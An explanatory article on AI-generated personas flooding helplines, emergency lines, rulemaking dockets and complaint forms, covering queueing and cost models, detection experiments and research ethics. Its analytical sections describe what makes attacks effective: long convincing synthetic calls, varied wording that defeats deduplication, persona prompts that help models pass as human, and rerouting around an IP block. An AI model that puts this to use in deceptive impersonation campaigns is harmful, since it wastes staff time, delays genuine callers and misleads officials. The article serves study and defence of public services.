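# AI-generated personas used to flood public channels staffed by people

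## How public channels work and what it means to flood them

Many public institutions have channels through which anyone can reach them, such as a telephone number, a web form or an open file of comments on a planned regulation. Staff with limited hours must answer or read what comes in. A *flood* is a surge of calls or submissions that substantially strains those staff. Floods are older than AI; campaign groups have long produced them with postcards and form letters. The newer element is the *machine persona*, a caller or writer that software produces and presents as a member of the public. Some are invented, and others carry a real person's name. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a persona's messages, and speech software can give it a voice.

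How much harm such personas can do depends on who handles a channel's input, what the institution must do with it, and how freely strangers may send it.

### Four channels

A phone helpline is the simplest case. A tax office, a benefits agency or a charity for people in crisis publishes a number, and paid agents or trained volunteers each take one call at a time. A tax office answers to a legislature for how it serves callers, while a charity largely sets its own rules. Neither can easily sort callers in advance, because agents learn what callers need only by talking to them. A crisis line that required identification would also deter some of the people it exists to help.

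Emergency call centres have stricter duties. In the United States, the staff who answer 911 calls, known as telecommunicators, have to establish what has happened and where, and then send help. Federal regulations in the eCFR's *911 Service* require mobile carriers to pass on all wireless 911 calls, whether or not the calls pass the carriers' own validation checks. Centres should answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds, according to the National Emergency Number Association's notice *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available*.

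These centres have little time to spare. Pennsylvania counted 7.5 million directly dialled 911 calls in 2024, averaging two minutes each, and in 2025 its centres reported that a fifth of their 2,685 telecommunicator posts were vacant. At that average, a hundred false calls would use up more than three hours of call time, in addition to the time of any ambulances sent. Many states told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that underfunding degrades their 911 service and makes call centres hard to staff, according to the FCC's *Sixteenth Annual Report to Congress* (2024).

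The third channel is the *comment docket*, the public file in which an agency collects comments on a proposed rule. In the United States, it is part of notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft regulation, takes comments, generally for 30 to 60 days, and then issues a final rule with an explanation. Agency staff read and sort the comments, sometimes using software. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as printed by the National Archives, requires the agency to let "interested persons" submit "written data, views, or arguments" and to consider the relevant matter in them. Courts also require an agency to show that it responded to any comment raising a significant issue, according to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work.

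An agency's duty to respond applies to each distinct point, regardless of who makes it or how often. Cultural Heritage Partners (2026), in a guide to writing adverse comments, advised that agencies need answer only distinct arguments and need not give an argument more weight because many people raised it. An agency can therefore answer a thousand copies of one objection once, but it might have to write a thousand answers if the objections were all different and each was significant.

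Section 553 does not require an agency to count comments for and against a proposed rule. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) states that an agency may not base its final rule on whether supporters outnumber opponents. The Administrative Conference, however, took no position on what consideration, if any, agencies should give to these numbers.

Dockets are designed to be open to anyone. *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the statute doesn't require commenters to identify themselves or agencies to check who they are. GAO added in 2020 that all the agencies it examined accept anonymous comments in practice.

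Complaint and tip forms are the fourth channel. Caseworkers at a regulator, an ombudsman or a police force read accounts of misconduct, decide which to pursue and often write back. Some of these bodies must by law open a file or reply by a deadline, while others may discard submissions that seem to lack substance. They accept messages from strangers because people who witness misconduct have usually never dealt with the institution and sometimes have reason to fear exposure. Many forms take free text of any length. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) identify legally mandated processing as one of the features that make a surge burdensome, because staff must spend effort on each submission whatever its merit.

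### Three kinds of flood

A *capacity attack* is a deliberate flood meant to use up staff time so that real users wait or are missed. Suppose a landlord, angry at a city's housing inspectors, sets software to ring the tenants' helpline 300 times a day. In each call, the software poses as a different tenant and tells a long, believable story about a broken boiler. Real tenants with no heating wait an hour or hang up. The landlord hardly cares about the content of the calls as long as each one is long. When the calls make the line itself unavailable, the attack is *telephony denial of service* (TDoS).

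In an *opinion attack*, the sender tries to mislead officials about what the public wants. For example, a solvent manufacturer might file 40,000 comments against a proposed safety limit, each signed by a fictitious dry cleaner. The attack works only if someone reads the comments, or a summary of them, and believes what they read.

People flood rulemaking dockets even though the number of comments carries no formal weight. The law professor Richard Pierce, in *The Harmful Public Misperception that Rulemaking is a Plebiscite*, traces mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments to the mistaken belief that the number of comments in a docket measures public opinion and should sway the agency. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Commenter's Checklist*, taken from the federal comment website, tries to correct this belief by explaining that the process is not a vote and that one well-supported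 comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters.

Pierce's explanation is sound but incomplete, because an opinion attack need not rely on a tally. The Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy group, has published an argument that who is speaking can matter to a rule. A commenter on disability regulations who uses a prosthetic leg knows something that the agency may not, and so does a commenter on air quality who lives among factories. This seems hard to deny, and if it is right, a few dozen invented patients or neighbours could mislead an agency that doesn't count comments at all. The Administrative Conference saw the same danger, noting that a false name may deceive an agency most when the commenter claims first-hand knowledge.

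In a *good-faith surge*, real people using AI for their own genuine requests together swamp the staff, with no attacker involved. For example, if an energy company sends out wrong bills and customers ask a chatbot what to do, it might draft each of them a three-page complaint, and an ombudsman who used to receive 200 letters a week might receive 2,000. Easier access had similar effects before chatbots. Schmitz and colleagues cite a 33% rise in reports after the introduction of an app for requesting city services in Boston.

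The boundaries between these kinds are sometimes unclear. Courts have long dealt with litigants who repeatedly file meritless claims, each of which they are entitled to file. A single flood can also serve two purposes, since 40,000 invented dry cleaners both mislead the agency and take up its time. An attack differs from a surge in its intention, which a call log doesn't show.

### Three separate questions

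Reports of flooding often conflate three claims that need separate proof: that the volume was abnormal, that the senders were fabricated, and that AI produced the messages.

To tell whether its call volume is abnormal, a call centre needs its own record for the same hour and season, because a large total alone is little evidence of flooding. For example, the County Commissioners Association of Pennsylvania put the national total at 215.2 million calls to 911 centres, but reported that the number had declined between 2021 and 2024. Schmitz and colleagues distinguish a rise in the number of requests from a rise in the complexity of each, and either can overload a caseworker.

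Fabrication can mean giving a machine persona an invented name or sending a message under a real person's name without their knowledge. A *malattributed comment* is one filed under the name of someone who did not write or approve it. To check for these, GAO surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments at ten agencies. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that between 5% and 30%, depending on the agency, said they had not made the comment. Some may have forgotten, and the survey could not reach commenters who left no email address, a majority at eight of the ten agencies.

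An *AI-assisted submission* is a message that AI helped to write, whether or not it comes from a real person. The Administrative Conference defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance came from software, and it notes separately that software can also submit comments. If a bot uploads 10,000 copies of a paragraph that a lobbyist typed, only the submission is automated.

Abnormal volume, fabricated identities and AI-written text can each occur without the other two. When a wildlife charity persuades 80,000 members to sign the same letter, the volume is abnormal, but the people are real and a human wrote the text. If a lobbyist submits a single letter drafted by an intern under a dead man's name, the identity is fabricated, but the volume is normal and no AI is involved. A woman who asks a chatbot to turn her notes into a complaint about her pension has sent an AI-assisted submission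 that is otherwise ordinary. These features can also occur in combination, as in the FCC's 2017 net neutrality docket, where millions of comments carried false identities years before ChatGPT existed.

Legal scholars drew similar distinctions before the current models arrived. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), an article in the *Administrative Law Review*, examines each type of comment and concludes that they did not then amount to a crisis for the regulatory state. That conclusion rests partly on interviews with agency staff in 2020, so it applies to a period when convincing text still took human labour. Schmitz and colleagues, writing four years later, make AI part of their definition of flooding. This suits a search for AI-related cases, but applying the definition to a given incident means assuming that AI was involved, which is the hardest point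 to establish.

### What AI changes

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) observed in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that investigators often discovered propaganda campaigns through copied and pasted text, and predicted that language models would remove this clue by wording each message differently. By 2026 any free chatbot can do this. This makes dockets harder to process, because some agencies rely on software that groups identical and nearly identical comments so that staff can read one and set the rest aside. An agency still has to answer a point only once, even if 5,000 differently worded comments make it, but a person or better software must first go through all 5,000 to find that they share the point.

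A persona can also keep up a conversation. A caseworker who doubted a complaint could once write back with a question, and a sender using a template had to pay someone to reply or stop responding. Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to hold such exchanges one on one and in real time. Schmitz and colleagues write that current AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act with some independence, can remember a case's history, reply before a deadline and make follow-up calls in a synthesised voice.

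Synthesised speech matters most on the telephone. An emergency call-taker recognises a recording within seconds and can hang up, but a synthesised voice that gives an address, hesitates and answers the next question can keep the call-taker on the phone for as long as a real emergency would.

Actual use has lagged behind these capabilities. In nearly all of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, people had a chatbot write the text and did everything else by hand. They also argue that the hardest-hit services had been resilient because a submission used to require effort and legal knowledge. AI lowers that barrier for a pensioner with a valid claim as well as for the landlord with the 300 boilers, so a surge alone is weak evidence of who is behind it.

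### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence settles all three questions. Models of cost and waiting time can show how much damage a given number of false calls would do and what they would cost the attacker, but not whether anyone has placed them. Experiments measure how often people or detection software mistake a machine persona for a person under controlled conditions. Official investigations are the best source of proof that particular people were fabricated, since investigators can contact the named individuals and compel firms to hand over records. Incident reports from phone and emergency lines establish that callers could not get through, but they are much weaker evidence of who or what was calling. Measurements across many dockets, complaint systems and courts can reveal abnormal volume and estimate the share of text that AI helped to write, but that share doesn't show whether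 the senders were real. Tests of defences measure how many false submissions a filter or an entry check stops, and the better tests also measure how many real people it turns away.

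## What models of cost and waiting time predict

A person with a grievance used to spend an evening finding the right form, working out the rules and drafting a letter to a public office, so few people wrote often, and those who did usually cared about the matter. Language models remove most of that effort, but caseworkers still read at the same speed. The models in this section all start from this gap between the effort of sending a message and the effort of reading it.

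The gap has opened well beyond government. The computer scientist Narayanan lists 50 kinds of message that have become easy to produce, including cover letters, insurance claims and public comments, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*. In one entry, taken from a sales magazine, a California cybersecurity firm cut the time to draft a personalised email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds.

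### Congested bureaucracy

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) applies this to public offices under the name "congested bureaucracy". It argues that the effort of filing an appeal or a records request kept the number of submissions within what staff could handle. A single sender with a language model can now produce many different, plausible submissions for almost nothing, and the agency often has a legal duty to process each one. Submissions could overwhelm offices even before AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local election offices so many records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to retrieving documents.

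Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare the situation to a congestion game, a model in which people share something, such as a road, that gets worse as more of them use it. They give no equations, but an invented example shows the mechanism. Ten developers compete for a planning officer's attention, which is worth $1,000 in total, and each gets a share equal to their share of the submissions. If a submission costs $30 to prepare, each developer does best by sending three when the others also send three. If the cost falls to $1, each sends 90. (With n senders, a total value V and a cost k per submission, each sends V(n − 1)/(n²k).) Each developer still spends $90 and gets a tenth of the attention, but the officer has 900 submissions to read instead of 30.

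All ten developers are real people acting within their rights, so the model covers a good-faith surge as well as an attack. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that better-behaved AI would not solve the problem, since no single submission has to be false or harmful. Their paper is a theoretical working draft. They do not determine the volume at which a comment system stops being useful, but propose simulations to find it.

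Scholars of public administration have studied the sender's costs for much longer, under the name "administrative burden". In 2015, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey divided this burden into learning costs (finding out what the rules are), compliance costs (filling in forms and gathering documents) and psychological costs (the strain of dealing with officials). Schmitz and colleagues match AI capabilities to all three. A chatbot can explain a regulation in plain language, draft the claim, and chase the reply for the claimant.

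Economists in this tradition assume that people apply when the benefit they expect outweighs the time, effort and money it takes to apply. Individuals often depart from this rule, for instance because of stigma, but it describes whole populations fairly well. It implies that AI should increase applications most where successful claims pay well and paperwork used to put people off. However, *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reviews evidence that digital systems can shift the burden of applying from citizens to government rather than remove it, and that they add new burdens for people with few digital skills.

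Data from US federal courts provide a partial test of these predictions. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases and found that the share brought by people without a lawyer rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The rise was concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents and absent from more complex ones, as would be expected if drafting costs had fallen. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the paper can't prove AI was the cause. That is fair, but an explanation without AI would also have to account for why the rise was concentrated in formulaic cases.

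### What a careful letter used to reveal

The effort of writing limited the number of messages and also gave the reader evidence about the sender. Economists call this a costly signal, after work by Michael Spence in 1973. If good candidates find a task easier than weak ones do, doing it well is evidence of being a good candidate. Making writing easy can destroy the signal even if the number of messages stays the same.

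The best measurements come from hiring. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where people bid for short jobs and attach a cover letter. In April 2023 the site gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a button that wrote a letter tailored to the job. Employers couldn't see who had used it. The researchers scored more than five million letters for tailoring by how much their distinctive words overlapped with those of the job post.

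Before the button was introduced, a worker whose letter was one standard deviation more tailored than average had about a 17% better chance of winning the job. Afterwards, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that an employer starts with a bidder) fell by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The workers who had written the most generic letters improved the most, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on. Workers sent more than three quarters of the machine-written letters within a minute of clicking the button.

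The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for applicants who didn't use the site's writing tool, by 36% compared with 70% for letters written with it. Some of these applicants may have used ChatGPT, whose stronger GPT-4 model had come out a month earlier, so the fall can't be attributed entirely to the site's tool. Still, employers seem to have begun discounting careful letters in general, including those that people had worked hard on.

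Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to simulate a market in which letters carried no information. Before language models, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher on their measure helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less. In the simulated market, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

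The observed market did better than this might suggest. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work. The two results are compatible, because a market can fill as many jobs as before with less suitable people. Employers could also use a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past work and reviews, and the link between this score and callbacks grew 22% stronger.

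Commenters on a docket that accepts anonymous submissions have no reputation scores. If officials take a detailed, well-organised comment as a sign that its writer knows or cares about the subject, they lose that clue once software can write such comments, and they have little to replace it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that this would happen even if an agency verified every commenter's identity, since real people use ghostwriting software too. An employer can also stop reading cover letters, whereas an agency must consider the relevant matter in its comments. The hiring evidence therefore probably understates the difficulty for a docket, although nobody has measured it there.

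### A helpline under load

On the telephone, the reader's burden takes the form of waiting. Call centres commonly plan their staffing with a formula called Erlang C. It assumes that calls arrive at random at a steady average rate, that call lengths vary randomly around an average, and that callers who find all staff busy wait their turn without hanging up.

The formula needs the number of staff, c, the average call length, h, and the load, a. The load is the number of calls per hour multiplied by the average length in hours, and it equals the average number of staff who are busy. The chance that a caller has to wait is

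P = T / (S + T), where T = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a) and S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

and the average wait over all callers is P × h / (c − a). The important part is c − a, the spare capacity. As it shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit.

An invented helpline has ten staff and receives 140 real calls an hour, each lasting three minutes. On average, seven staff are talking and three are free. About 22% of callers have to wait, and the average wait across all callers is 13 seconds. The next step is to add false calls of the same length.

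| False calls per hour | Average staff busy | Callers who wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 22% | 13 seconds |
| 25 | 8.25 | 47% | 48 seconds |
| 50 | 9.5 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 55 | 9.75 | 91% | 11 minutes |
| 60 | 10.0 | all | grows without limit |

The first 25 false calls add about half a minute to the average wait, and the next 25 add more than four minutes. Together, the 50 false calls raise the total number of calls by little more than a third, but they make the average wait more than 20 times as long and cut the share of calls answered within 15 seconds from 83% to 21%. Emergency centres, which should answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds, have to keep much more capacity idle than this helpline does, and vacant posts reduce that spare capacity.

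The length of calls matters as much as their number because the load is the product of the two. The helpline has 180 spare staff-minutes an hour. Either 60 calls of three minutes or 12 calls of 15 minutes would use them up. If the attacker halves the number of calls from 50 to 25 and doubles their length to six minutes, the load stays at 9.5, but the average wait rises slightly, to about six minutes, because busy staff take longer to come free. If staff instead recognise each of the 50 false calls and end it after 30 seconds, the average wait stays under 20 seconds.

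This is why a convincing voice is more useful to an attacker than a large supply of recordings. A machine persona that answers questions about its boiler for 15 minutes does as much damage as 30 calls that staff end after 30 seconds each, and a cap on the number of calls from one source doesn't limit how long each call lasts.

### Reading a docket

Written comments don't need an immediate answer, so the staff time they require can be estimated by multiplying the number of comments by the time it takes to read each one. Suppose a proposed rule receives 20,000 comments, all worded differently, and each takes three minutes to read. Reading them all would take 1,000 staff hours, which is about six months of full-time work for one person or two and a half weeks for a team of ten. If the comments were identical, someone could read the text once, in three minutes, and record the number of copies.

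Before language models, a campaign could either send identical letters, which were easy to produce but also easy for staff to dismiss, or find thousands of people willing to write different ones. With a language model, a campaign can produce different letters without those writers, although software that groups comments by meaning can save staff some of the reading.

Reading a random sample of the comments would show an agency the balance of opinion, but could miss issues that few people raise. A sample of 400 from the 20,000 comments would take 20 hours to read and would show the share in favour to within about five percentage points. But US agencies must respond to significant issues whoever raises them, so a capacity attack that leads an agency to sample puts people with unusual points most at risk of being missed. If only one comment in the docket identifies a fatal error in the rule,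 the sample has a 2% chance of including it.

The gap between the attacker's costs and the defender's is also much wider in the docket than on the phone. If a language model costs $15 per million words, 20,000 comments of 200 words cost $60 to write. If staff cost $40 an hour, the same comments cost $40,000 to read, several hundred times as much. On the phone, a persona has to keep talking for as long as it occupies a staff member. If synthesised speech costs ten cents a minute, the 50 false calls to the helpline cost $15 an hour, and the three extra staff needed to bring the average wait back to its old level cost $120 an hour, eight times as much. These prices are assumptions, but the difference between the channels is large enough to hold under other reasonable ones.

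### What the models leave out

Erlang C assumes that callers never hang up. A variant called Erlang A allows for those who do. If callers to the invented helpline are willing to wait five minutes on average, the 50 false calls produce an average wait of only about 27 seconds, because the queue shortens whenever someone gives up. The number who give up rises from about three an hour to 17. A manager who watched only the average wait would think the problem was mild, even though five or six times as many callers as usual were going unanswered. Software can wait indefinitely, so in an actual attack a larger share of those who hung up would be real people, and some would call again and lengthen the queue.

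The five-minute figure is also a long-run average. With so little spare capacity, a queue that starts empty in the morning takes several hours to reach that average, so a 20-minute attack would do much less damage than the table suggests. Staff can also shorten calls or divert routine questions to a recorded message. This is a nuisance on a housing line, but on a crisis line, cutting people off after 30 seconds because they sound odd would itself be harmful.

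On the sender's side, the models include the cost of producing the text but not the work of delivering it. Submitting a message can mean clicking through a form, supplying a working email address or finding a telephone line that the network will connect. If a person needs two minutes to upload each of 20,000 comments, delivery takes 667 hours, two thirds of the time the agency needs to read them, and the attacker loses most of the advantage. Freelancer.com also restricts delivery by limiting how many bids a worker may submit each month, from six on a free account to 100 on the cheapest plan that included the writing tool. Cui and colleagues suggest that these limits may explain why they saw no large increase in applications, even though the letters had become free to write. Delivery protects a channel only while it takes work, and software that fills in web forms removes that work.

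Institutions also adapt. On Freelancer.com, employers gave less weight to tailored letters within the first month, and those who had hired on the site before made a larger adjustment than newcomers. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the cases they studied, and in a quarter of them had introduced AI tools of their own. They judge the effects so far to be moderate and a collapse of services unlikely, though they could only detect surges that someone publicly blamed on AI.

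Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that societies will adjust unaided, as they did to the printing press and the internet, because this time they may have years rather than decades. The evidence so far is more favourable to adaptation than their argument suggests. Their stronger point is that adaptation can keep an institution running but leave it serving the public worse. An overwhelmed office can quickly introduce fees, identity checks or more complicated forms, but these shut out people with little money or time, and AI triage makes its own mistakes about whom to hear.

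### Whether the old friction was worth having

Many scholars of administrative burden would object to treating the loss of friction as a problem, as everything so far has done, because they think the friction itself does harm. If a widow doesn't claim a pension she is owed because the form is too hard to complete, the pension office has a short queue but has failed at its job. On this view, AI that fills in the form helps the public, and the surge in claims that follows is demand the office should already have been meeting.

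Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that some governments tolerate or deliberately keep burdensome procedures because these hold down the number of claims. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past, so it would overspend if everyone entitled to a benefit applied. Burdensome procedures are also hardest on people who are poorer or less comfortable with computers, though their claims are no weaker than other people's.

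The classic defence of friction comes from the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, who argued in 1982 that a tedious procedure can direct help to those who need it most, since others won't bother. Whether it does depends on who gives up, so evidence that friction was useful in one setting doesn't carry over to another. On Freelancer.com, able workers found it easier to write a tailored letter, so effort sorted people roughly as employers wanted. With disability benefits the opposite may well happen, because the most seriously ill applicants are likely to find a 30-page form the hardest.

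In *Artificial Access to Justice*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that court complaints flagged as probably AI-written were no more likely to win than others and more likely to be dismissed. Levy, in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, said that people without a lawyer still very rarely win and that it is unclear whether they have gained real access to justice. The effort of drafting may have kept out some hopeless cases in the past. But sound claims can also fail because nobody competent argues them, and dismissal rates don't distinguish these from hopeless ones.

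The objection is persuasive for good-faith surges but has little force against attacks. Erlang C gives the same five-minute wait whether the 50 extra calls come from tenants with broken boilers or from a landlord's software. If they come from tenants, the city can hire an eleventh agent, which would cut the average wait to about a minute, and the number of tenants who need to call is limited. A landlord can offset each new agent by adding 20 calls an hour, which would cost $6 an hour at ten cents a minute.

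## What experiments show about telling machine personas from people

The hypothetical helpline could handle 50 false calls an hour if staff recognised each one within 30 seconds. An agency could likewise disregard comments from fictitious dry cleaners if its staff could spot them. Researchers have tested whether people can tell machine personas from real people, first in written messages and later in live conversation and synthetic speech.

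### Two early experiments

In October 2019 Max Weiss, a final-year student at Harvard, flooded a real docket with machine-written comments. The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) was collecting comments on Idaho's plan to attach work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. Weiss's paper, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, describes how he trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 states. The model produced 179,034 new comments. Weiss read about 2,000 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.

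A program then pasted the comments into the web form over four days, pausing for a random time after each. After 897 comments, the site stopped accepting connections from Weiss's university address, so the program sent the rest through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. All 1,001 reached the docket, where they made up 55% of the 1,810 comments. Weiss estimated that such an operation would cost under $100. Some of the personas claimed first-hand knowledge, including a social worker with 35 years' experience and a diabetic parent worried about paying for medicine.

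Weiss next recruited readers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Of 198 recruits, 108 qualified by classifying at least five of six easy examples correctly. Each then judged 20 comments drawn from a pool of 50 by the bot and 50 by people. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. They judged 69% of the bot's comments and 67% of the people's comments to be human, so they mostly answered "human" for both kinds. Nobody who saw a comment from an invented "physician and health educator" identified it as the bot's. Readers often misjudged real comments that had odd punctuation or a leftover instruction from a campaign's template.

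The result partly reflects Weiss's editing, since about half of the comments Weiss read were too poor to use. The readers were online workers who spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment, and an analyst who knows Medicaid might have noticed more.

In 2020, Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested state legislators in their ordinary work by sending more than 7,000 of them about 32,000 emails on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Undergraduates wrote half and GPT-3 wrote the other half, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. The researchers assigned the emails at random and compared reply rates. Their 2023 account, Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, reports a 2% difference overall and none on three of the six issues.

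Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reported that some of the replies were personal. One machine persona was a 15-year-old girl with a pregnant friend.

However, reply rates measure deception only indirectly. If an office sends everyone a standard acknowledgement, both kinds of letter get the same reply without anyone considering who wrote them. A reply also doesn't show that a letter had influence, since a legislator can answer politely and vote as planned. An unanswered letter can still have influence if an assistant adds it to a tally of constituents' views.

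Officials may also change their behaviour once they expect machine-written letters. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) sets out to study such effects. If legislators came to discount careful letters, as employers did on Freelancer.com, real constituents would lose influence even if no machine persona fooled anyone.

### The ethics of testing live channels

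Both experiments used working public channels and people who had not agreed to take part. In the last days of the comment period, fabricated opinions filled much of a docket about whether poor people might lose their health insurance, and could have misled anyone who consulted it then. The 32,000 emails took up time that legislators' offices could have spent on constituents. The people affected by an experiment like this would find it hard to distinguish from a small attack.

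Weiss defends the experiment by citing its safeguards and its purpose. Weiss stopped at about 1,000 comments to avoid overwhelming the site and ended each with a short tag. On the first working day after the comment period closed, Weiss gave CMS a list of the submissions and withdrew them all, and CMS supported their removal. Weiss also withheld the submission script and warned readers not to repeat the exercise.

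Weiss had seen how much effort advocacy groups put into gathering good comments and ran the experiment to help agencies understand the consequences of their policies, according to Harvard University's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020). A hostile sender would not have disclosed the submissions. Weiss also opposed criminal penalties for bot submissions to sites that accept anonymous comments, arguing that they would deter researchers but not attackers, who run almost no risk of being caught. Technology Science, the journal that published the experiment, has proposed further studies in which researchers submit machine-written comments and then withdraw them.

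This defence covers only part of the experiment. Without an agency's cooperation, Weiss could find out whether its site would stop a bot only by submitting comments to the live site. But the test of readers needed no live submissions, because Weiss could have shown them comments that never entered the docket. Withdrawing the comments protected the final decision but could not restore any time staff had already spent on them, and legislators who answer an invented teenager lose time too. An agency could avoid much of the problem by commissioning the test itself and telling its managers in advance.

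Later experiments have mostly used volunteers who know they may be dealing with a machine. This removes most of the ethical difficulty, but it also makes them more suspicious than a caseworker reading complaints would be.

### Conversations in text

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the Turing test in which undergraduates and paid online participants each exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then judged which was the person. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that after five minutes, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, they would have picked it 50% of the time, so GPT-4.5 seemed more human to them than the people did.

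GPT-4.5's score depended on instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without them, it scored 36%. Judges tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, but a model can imitate both on request. In a repeat with 205 new participants and longer, 15-minute conversations, judges still picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time.

The undergraduates did slightly better than the online participants, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests this was because they could question each other about campus life. A housing officer who knows the estate might have a similar advantage, though an AI agent with web access could look up some of the answers.

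Staff who handle complaints usually read messages without a real person to compare the sender with. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones came closer to this situation by giving 50 students 50 transcripts each of earlier conversations. The students were right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the people who had asked the questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. They recognised 53% of the machines and wrongly suspected 27% of the humans. They did not improve with practice, though nobody told them their scores as they went. They took GPT-4o for human 84% of the time when it had instructions to write informally and make mistakes, but only 30% of the time when it was simply told to seem human.

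Other researchers doubt that such results amount to passing Turing's test. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's original instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that quick online games are an easy version of the test, in which people themselves perform poorly. One such game, *Human or Not?*, gave players two minutes. They recognised a bot 60% of the time, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026).

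The objection matters for claims about machine intelligence, but much less for public channels. A caseworker with 80 complaints to read won't question each sender closely, so a short, easy test may resemble the caseworker's work more than a rigorous one would.

How well people detect AI also depends on the quality of the model. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,916 human judges labelled AI conversation as AI only 47% of the time. In live questioning, judges always told GPT-3.5-Turbo from a person, but they did not always do so with Llama 3 70B when its safeguards were disabled. All these systems are older than those an attacker could use by late 2026.

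### Synthetic voices

In most voice experiments, people hear short recordings and judge whether a person or a machine is speaking. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners correctly identified AI voices about 60% of the time. When they compared a voice clone with a recording of the person it copied, they thought both came from the same speaker about 80% of the time. The 80% figure matters most where staff know the caller, which is rare on a public helpline.

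Results elsewhere vary widely. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a study in which more than 1,200 people averaged 73% accuracy, and a meta-analysis of only eight results that put the average at 62%. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners to 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls scored below chance. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which speech software now copies, and often took real people for machines. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), an online study from December 2025, listeners correctly labelled fully synthetic speech just 8.3% of the time, but the study used only five such recordings. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) notes that audio quality and advance warning affect the outcome, which may explain some of the variation.

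Machines do much worse in spoken conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and put the recordings into an online game with 397 players. Players judged the systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well, but their rhythm was too regular, they rarely used fillers such as "um", and they expressed emotion unconvincingly. The researchers had evened out the pauses between speakers, which removed a clue that a call-taker would normally have.

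Live video gives a similar result. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5% of people who had talked to an AI agent on screen said they had realised it was an AI within ten seconds. However, they reported this time afterwards, and many had noticed the agent's movements or face, which they could not have seen on a telephone call.

A machine persona probably cannot yet hold a 15-minute call about a broken boiler as easily as the recordings alone suggest. Newer systems may do better, since those that Li and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. Staff also cannot safely treat an odd voice as proof that a caller is a machine, because a caller in shock may sound flat and one who cannot speak may use a speech device.

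Short training has not helped much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found changes in listeners' brain activity but no improvement in their answers. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* reports that short warnings about how well AI can imitate regional accents did make listeners less inclined to assume that a voice was human. But listeners can become more suspicious without becoming more accurate, and on a crisis line this could lead volunteers to doubt more of the real callers.

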